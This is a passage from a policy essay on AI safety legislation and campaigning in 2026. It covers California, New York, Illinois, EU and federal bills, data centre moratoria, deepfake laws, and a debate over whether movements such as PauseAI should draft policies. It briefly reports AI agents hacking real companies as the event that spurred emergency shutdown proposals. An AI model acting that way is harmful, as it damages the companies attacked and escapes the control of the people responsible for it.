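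Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". The bill has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

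California moved faster because it had more to build on. On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already proposed in 2019 that governments license private organisations to regulate AI.

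Nine days later, the California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials whether the state should require companies to house such organisations in their laboratories and to build a "kill switch" for frontier models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill the governor had vetoed two years earlier.

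The order mentions the public only in its preamble, which says that the revelations had led many Americans, and some company leaders, to call for slower development and stricter rules. Public alarm gave Newsom a reason to act, but his instructions concern auditors, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, all of which specialists had already proposed. Six days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for evaluators with employee-like access.

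Officials took two months to produce their recommendations, with advice from Hadfield and three other experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to shut down a model in an emergency and to limit recursive self-improvement.

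California legislators introduced new AI bills on December 7. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes AB 1 as a tougher SB 53, with embedded evaluators, stronger enforcement and a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research, and could let the state limit how quickly models improve. A third bill would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium as temporary. Encode and the state's justice department are co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, which brings the number of major AI safety bills Encode has sponsored in California to four. None of the new bills is law yet. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also supports new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session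 with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

### Data centres, children and fake nudes

Residents who oppose a data centre can often get a rule passed within weeks. A town board can pause construction with a short ordinance and enforce it by withholding permits. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. In August 2026, more than a thousand people joined dozens of protests against AI companies and data centres across the United States, according to In These Times. That is a small turnout for a national campaign, but a large share of a town's voters may attend a single council meeting.

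Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to use this local anger to get national laws on AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, March 2026) would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed such laws. According to Gizmodo, the laws would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, protect people against higher electricity prices, and include measures to prevent job losses. Unlike a town's moratorium, this one would use a halt in construction to get rules on AI models themselves. The bill has not passed.

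The draft text carries the label of the Senate's Legislative Counsel, an office that turns senators' ideas into legal language. A campaign with a sympathetic senator can therefore get a bill drafted without hiring its own lawyers, as long as someone decides what the bill should do. The bill's first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the 2023 pause letter, which had stopped no training runs but helped justify the bill three years later.

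Laws on children and fake sexual images have also come quickly. In autumn 2023, boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Two of the girls campaigned for a federal law, later with help from First Lady Melania Trump. The Take It Down Act passed the House 409–2 and became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Congress still has not passed a comparable law on catastrophic risk.

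In Europe, public anger in January 2026 over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had been undressing women and children in photographs on request, led to a ban on AI "nudification" apps, a rule the public could easily understand. The ban took effect on December 2, about eleven months later, whereas the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The amendment that contained the ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few people were following those rules, and the delay gave companies more time to comply with them.

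Harms that people feel tend to get rules sooner, but there are exceptions. In the EU, duties that cover loss of control took effect more than a year before the nudification ban. California signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in AI. Families can sue under SB 243, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties. Newsom vetoed a stricter child-safety bill the day he signed SB 243, so strong public feeling does not guarantee the strictest law.

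Harms that people experience directly are also easier to write rules about. The victim of a fake photograph can testify, and a legislator can ban such images without understanding how the model works. Loss of control had neither advantage until AI agents began hacking real companies. Within about two months, California officials were recommending emergency shutdown powers, so a vivid incident may matter more than whether the danger is personal or catastrophic.

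### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who drafted it | Main requirement | What it lost on the way | Enforcement and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Wiener and three nonprofits | Audits, shutdown, no unreasonably dangerous releases | A new agency, criminal penalties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Wiener and nonprofits, following an expert report | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Outside audits | Attorney general; in force |
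| RAISE Act | Bores and Gounardes, then the governor | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Ban on dangerous releases, larger fines | State office and attorney general; from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators, after talks with companies and a nonprofit | Similar to SB 53, with yearly audits | An earlier start for some duties | Attorney general; from 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | EU institutions, then expert chairs | Assess and reduce severe risks | Risk duties for less capable models | European Commission; in force |
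| June 2026 order | Trump administration | Voluntary early access to models | Not public | Federal officials; in operation |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The sponsors and their staff | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Nothing yet | A proposed new department; not passed |
| AB 1 and SB 27 | California legislators, Encode, state justice department | Embedded evaluators, limits on AI research | Nothing yet | Introduced in December 2026 |

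### How well the drafting argument fits

California best fits the argument that alarm creates an opening and prepared drafters fill it. In 2024 the governor vetoed a state bill with audits and a shutdown mechanism. In 2026, after the hacking, the same governor asked for both, because voters' mood had changed even though the ideas hardly had. The two rival congressional plans of September 3 also fit, because different drafters responded to similar alarm with very different bills.

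The laws of 2024 and 2025 are good evidence about who drafts AI rules but almost no evidence about the effect of mass pressure, because there was so little of it. The events of autumn 2026 are more relevant but harder to interpret. Within a few weeks, AI agents hacked companies, chief executives asked for a slowdown, an election approached, and campaign groups gained thousands of supporters. Newsom issued his order a month before the American walkout. The order could have been a response to any of the earlier events, and one governor's decision isn't enough to separate their effects.

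Competition between politicians may also explain part of it. Cappelletti reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Newsom and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, were rushing to publish AI plans that September. The offices of Newsom and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois have each called their state's rules "nation-leading". If these politicians are trying to outdo each other, as Nixon and Muskie did over clean air, the next laws could be stricter than any nonprofit's draft. So far, though, the main provisions in California's new bills resemble proposals that experts, nonprofits or companies had already made.

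Illinois fits this pattern less well, because companies helped shape the text and still accepted a duty that California had dropped. Industry drafters therefore do not always produce the weakest available rule. The companies may have judged that yearly audits against their own plans were worth accepting to get similar laws in several states.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic fits this pattern least. No campaign had demanded it, no legislator had drafted it, and it came three months before alarm about AI agents peaked. Officials used a power that Congress had created for other purposes to take two leading models off the market for almost three weeks. Officials who already have enough legal power can act, and later reverse their decision, without a movement or a bill.

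## Should AI campaigners offer policies?

People who want strict AI rules disagree about whether a mass campaign should help write them. Some think campaigners should build public pressure and let governments work out the details. Others think pressure without a proposal leads to the wrong law. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks AI safety advocates shouldn't try to build a popular movement at all.

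### The case for leaving the design open

*Explaining the Joke*, a post by a PauseAI member on the web forum LessWrong, summarises the view of Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. According to this summary, Elmore argues that formulating specific policies is the job of elected governments. She thinks it is useful for campaigners to have ideal policies ready, but more important that the public supports what those policies should achieve. Elmore goes further than warning about AI, since she campaigns for a pause, but she would leave most of the details of how it would work to officials.

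One argument for campaigning without policy proposals is that broad coalitions need broad demands. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies itself with other constituencies. A nurse who fears for her job and a father worried about chatbots may both march against AI companies, but neither has much reason to care how many calculations a training run takes. The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* included the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups. They agreed on 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), but would probably find it much harder to agree on a bill.

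However, a coalition can agree on specific demands even if its members have different motives. Felix De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, if they agree with its proposed solutions. In the same article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement's many groups can work together because they share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. AI groups don't yet have an equivalent shared goal. For example, a pause on new models would do little for an illustrator whose pictures a company has already copied.

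The case also assumes that elected bodies should choose the details. They should make the final decision, but a campaign that offers a draft doesn't take that decision away from them, and industry lobbyists will offer drafts anyway. McCoy himself says that Congress will act on AI, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law. Labour groups are already taking part. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a joint letter on what federal AI legislation should do for employees. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, signed the letter after Congress had received it.

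Elmore cites the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage and Prohibition as proof that advocacy works. These campaigns are weak evidence for leaving policy design open, because suffragists knew exactly what their amendment would do, and the Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign for Prohibition, helped write the law that enforced it.

*Explaining the Joke* argues, more originally, that the demand for a pause matters less than what governments would have to build to meet it. The post imagines an enforced international pause that lasts only five minutes. It would achieve nothing directly, but it could happen only if countries had negotiated an agreement, set up monitoring, and won their voters' support for giving up some sovereignty. A world that could do all that would be much better placed to manage AI. This is persuasive for a pause that is international and enforced, but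 the slogan "pause AI" specifies neither, so a government could meet the demand by collecting voluntary pledges from its own companies, without building any of this capacity.

Another premise is that technical targets change too fast for a movement to follow. For example, companies long ago passed the GPT-4 limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. *Explaining the Joke* describes society's response to AI as too chaotic to control precisely, and recommends making broadly good decisions and acting when an opportunity appears.

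But a numerical threshold stays workable for longer when it triggers safety duties than when it sets a ban. A ban on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations would now outlaw products that millions of people use. The EU's AI Act still uses the same number to trigger safety duties, and California legislators proposed it again for that purpose in December 2026. When more models cross the threshold, more companies have to do the safety tests. A campaign can also demand a limit and let a regulator update the number.

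### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 when AI protests were still tiny, argues that under vague pressure, politicians are rewarded for any rule that looks like regulation. Many laws would satisfy voters who want "AI regulation" without making a catastrophe less likely. Policy organisations can't easily correct this by citing the protests. A lobbyist for compulsory testing has to persuade a senator that the marchers will reward a vote for testing. If the marchers have never mentioned testing, the senator has reason to doubt it, and can use the same march to justify a weaker bill.

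This is a good argument for precise pressure over vague pressure, but it doesn't show that vague pressure is worse than none. For example, California's recommendations for emergency shutdown powers followed public alarm that included almost no specific demands. Leicht also doesn't object to modest laws as such, and he worries at least as much about strict laws that are badly designed. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), he favours starting with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then building a market for outside assessment, and only then adding targeted rules to fix problems the assessors find.

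Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, because most people who join will dislike AI for reasons other than catastrophe, such as jobs, inequality or distrust of technology companies, and those causes have larger lobbies. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) similarly predicts that most people in AI politics will care mainly about how AI affects the beliefs and agendas they already had. Leicht thinks that when negotiators have to drop something, they will drop what matters only to people worried about catastrophe. Campaigners might get a pause but no limits on exporting chips, or barriers to releasing models but no limits on what companies develop internally.

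Leicht thinks that passing a bill without one of its clauses can be worse than not passing it. If only the United States paused, he argues, chips, money and researchers would eventually regroup elsewhere, in countries where voters might have no influence over AI. An effective pause therefore needs a treaty, which takes much longer to negotiate than a domestic law. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic law, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later.

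*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that the data centre moratorium Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 includes export controls, which would ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Leicht had mentioned these controls, but he thinks supply chains would move to get around them. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls them a stopgap at best, and notes that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and doesn't discuss how to reach a treaty. So the coalition kept the clause that safety advocates most needed, but the bill left their hardest problem unsolved.

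McCoy replies to the danger of capture by arguing that AI safety will be left out entirely if it stays out of ordinary politics. There is also some evidence that worries about different AI risks don't compete in people's minds. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But Leicht's argument is about bargaining over a bill, where causes do compete, and we can't infer from the experiments which would win.

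A broad coalition can also end up helping politicians whose other aims some members oppose. Spitfire News reports that a Humans First organiser praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's national framework for AI. Blackburn also co-sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act, and Spitfire News argues that she wants to use that bill to limit what young people can read about LGBTQ subjects.

Leicht's remaining objection is that support looks artificial when funders and professional organisers build it. He thinks the Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws depended on senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. In his view, politicians care little about an organised group's 5,000 votes and much more about what the group reveals about everyone else, which is much less if someone recruited its members.

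Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an openly hostile article, called Humans First a fake grassroots movement and claimed that its Instagram account had once shown almost nobody except the staff of organisations linked to effective altruism. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay critical of the group, and Elon Musk echoed it, according to *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The accusation may not have hurt the wider cause, since large majorities of Americans still supported safety standards that September. It also gives campaigners no reason to offer policies or to avoid them, because it concerns how a group recruits and pays for its work, and groups that propose bills are just as exposed to it as groups that don't.

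### Who might redirect the pressure

Some AI safety advocates discuss a more deliberate kind of capture. They think that if a movement gathers a lot of political will without directing it, people who are better at politics will direct it instead.

For example, campaigners might win a law requiring a panel to approve all advanced AI research. The leading companies have formed a body for "industry self-regulation", and they persuade the government to give it seats on the panel because nobody else has the expertise. The panel then rejects most applications from outsiders but approves the leading companies' own projects as safety research. The public thinks the government has stopped a dangerous race, but it has protected these companies from competition.

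People who make this argument cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways. Some historians think the railways later used the commission to limit competition among themselves.

Even this outcome might be safer than an open race because fewer companies would be competing, but that depends on whether the companies on the panel slow down or keep racing each other with less supervision. Any attempt to regulate AI, including a quiet one by experts, risks this outcome, but a campaign that has said nothing about who should sit on the panel will find it especially hard to object. A campaign could reduce the risk with one specific demand, that nobody with a financial interest in an AI company may vote on a research application.

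No AI law passed from 2023 to 2026 gave companies this much power over their rivals. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies' promises, but it doesn't let them judge anyone else's research. The scenario is worth guarding against mainly because several campaigns, including PauseAI, want some kind of approval body.

### Can Leicht reject both vague and fixed demands?

Leicht objects to fixed demands as well as vague ones. Useful AI policy keeps changing, he says, because it depends on factors such as how competitive Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models instead of training them. A small group of experts can drop one proposal and adopt another, but members of a mass movement may see that change as a betrayal, so the movement keeps an outdated demand.

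Both objections can be true, since a demand for "AI regulation" may lead to an empty law and a demand for a limit based on GPT-4 may lead to an obsolete one. They rule out a useful movement only if every possible demand is too vague or too fixed.

Leicht himself gives road safety as a counterexample. Campaigners who want fewer road deaths can switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits, because they can measure their progress by the number of deaths. He thinks AI campaigners have no similar measure, since nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Some apparent victories could backfire, for example if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally.

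AI campaigners have no equivalent of the death count, but they can still observe some of what makes a catastrophe less likely, such as whether someone outside the company has tested a model and whether that person had the power to stop its release.

Leicht's example of a movement that couldn't change its goal is also weaker than it looks. He notes that the Brexit campaign united many kinds of voters around a single policy, and that the UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, later led Reform UK to about 14 per cent of the vote in the 2024 general election, with immigration as its main issue. So a movement can change its demands, though the new ones may not be well designed.

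*Seductive Salience* (Leicht, April 2026) advises working out policies before the public starts paying attention and suggesting them to politicians who are likely to need them. Leicht also thinks high public attention is much better at blocking a law than at producing a precise one, so he would delay that attention where possible. He accepts that this raises a democratic problem, but argues that elected representatives deserve some time to work on AI before the public judges the results. Elmore also appeals to elected representatives, but wants the public to pressure them first. The news about AI agents in September 2026 made delay much less realistic, but didn't weaken Leicht's advice to prepare policies early.

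### Principles, tests and a division of labour

A campaign could commit to principles while staying flexible about the policies used to implement them. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU's institutions, asks governments to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them. This demand doesn't specify a test or a threshold, but putting the burden of proof on companies is a major policy choice. The petition's call to "keep humans in control of AI" is so vague by comparison that almost any politician could endorse it and then vote for almost anything.

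The petition also shows how loose wording can cause trouble even when the principle is clear. In one place, the pause would last until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. In another, it would last until someone has drafted a global treaty. MIRI has already drafted one, so a minister who read the petition literally could declare the second condition met.

Another option is to publish a few tests that any bill must pass to win the campaign's support. For example:

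- Does someone independent of the company test the model itself?
- Can a bad result stop the company from using or releasing it?
- Can officials tighten the requirements without waiting for a new law?

California's SB 53 fails all three tests. Illinois's SB 315 fails the first because its audits check only whether a company complies with its own standards. New York's RAISE Act passes the third. The EU's rules come closest to passing all three because they combine outside evaluation with the power to restrict sales.

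Tests like these avoid many of the problems Leicht sees in both kinds of demand. They are specific enough to show when a rule is only symbolic, and they contain no numbers that will be out of date in a year. They also require much less legal work than a bill. A volunteer could learn them in an evening and ask a candidate about them at a public meeting.

The campaign has to be willing to oppose a bill that doesn't meet its demands. This is difficult because some coalition partners may want to accept the bill to protect jobs or children, and a modest law can be a useful starting point for a stricter one. Companies can also exploit the wording, for example by hiring an "independent" tester that gets most of its income from them.

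A movement can also divide the work, with some groups organising protests and others writing policy. Elmore thinks public advocacy can happen alongside policy and technical work because it needs different skills. Leicht would prefer several small groups that each represent a particular constituency, and his model is Encode, which has sponsored several California bills. They disagree about whether to build a large general movement, but both expect someone to draft policy.

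This arrangement works badly if the protesters don't say whose draft they support. Encode's bills would let companies continue under supervision, while ControlAI's would ban superintelligence. A legislator can't tell which of these "Freeze AI" marchers want. The protesters can leave the drafting to others, but they have to choose between the bills, or at least say what each would need to contain. Choosing also has a drawback if the drafting group wants to keep its distance, since experiments suggest that moderates gain from radicals mainly when the public can tell them apart.

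A campaign without lawyers can therefore reasonably leave the drafting to others. It has much less excuse for lacking a few tests to judge a new law by, because without them it can't tell its supporters whether the law is what they marched for.

### What happened to Britain's climate assembly

Campaigners can instead leave policy design to members of the public, through a citizens' assembly. Britain has already tried one after the protest movement Extinction Rebellion asked for it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that the movement's third demand was for the government to create a citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice and be "led by the decisions" it made.

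In June 2019 six House of Commons committees announced a citizens' assembly on how to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Extinction Rebellion's *Response to Select Committees announcing a Citizens’ Assembly* (2019) welcomed this as an important first step. By the time Climate Assembly UK first met in January 2020, Extinction Rebellion (2020) was saying that it did not meet the movement's demand. The government could ignore the assembly completely, and assembly members could not change the target from 2050 to 2025, the date the movement wanted. Parliament had granted the protesters an assembly but had already settled the target date, which mattered most to them.

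The assembly's report, published in September 2020, set out a "clear, internally consistent and timely path" to the target, according to *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK*, an inquiry by the Commons committee on business and energy. Renwick told the committee in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Alan Renwick, Constitution Unit, University College London* that the government's official climate advisers had engaged very closely with the recommendations and that ministers had responded positively. He wanted the government to answer every recommendation and explain any it rejected.

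In July 2021, more than two years after the announcement, the BEIS Committee's *Climate Assembly UK* (2021) concluded that the government's promises had "not resulted in sufficient action". Researchers who evaluated the assembly were more positive about the method. According to Newcastle University's *Citizens’ assemblies promote political debate and decision making* (2021), they thought more assemblies would help the public scrutinise the government alongside parliamentary committees.

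France's assembly had more political weight because President Emmanuel Macron set it up himself. Carbon Brief cites press reports that he accepted all but three of its 149 recommendations. Yet *AI and Democratic Publics* says the French experiment appears to have failed, and criticises this kind of deliberation for treating the public as disinterested individuals who exchange reasons. Real publics consist largely of organised groups. Once an assembly disbands, ministers can drop its recommendations with little political risk unless some organisation takes them up.

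Pull the Plug wants its AI assemblies to be legally binding. Extinction Rebellion decided not to insist on this for climate assemblies, arguing that a binding assembly would be very hard to achieve in law and that asking for one would cause delay. It thought publicity and public pressure were more likely to make a government act.

The wording of an AI assembly's question would matter too. If ministers asked how Britain could enjoy the benefits of AI while managing the risks, members might never discuss whether companies should build superintelligence at all. Pull the Plug could leave the content of the rules to the assembly but still publish the exact question it wants members to answer and propose a fair way to choose the experts who advise them.
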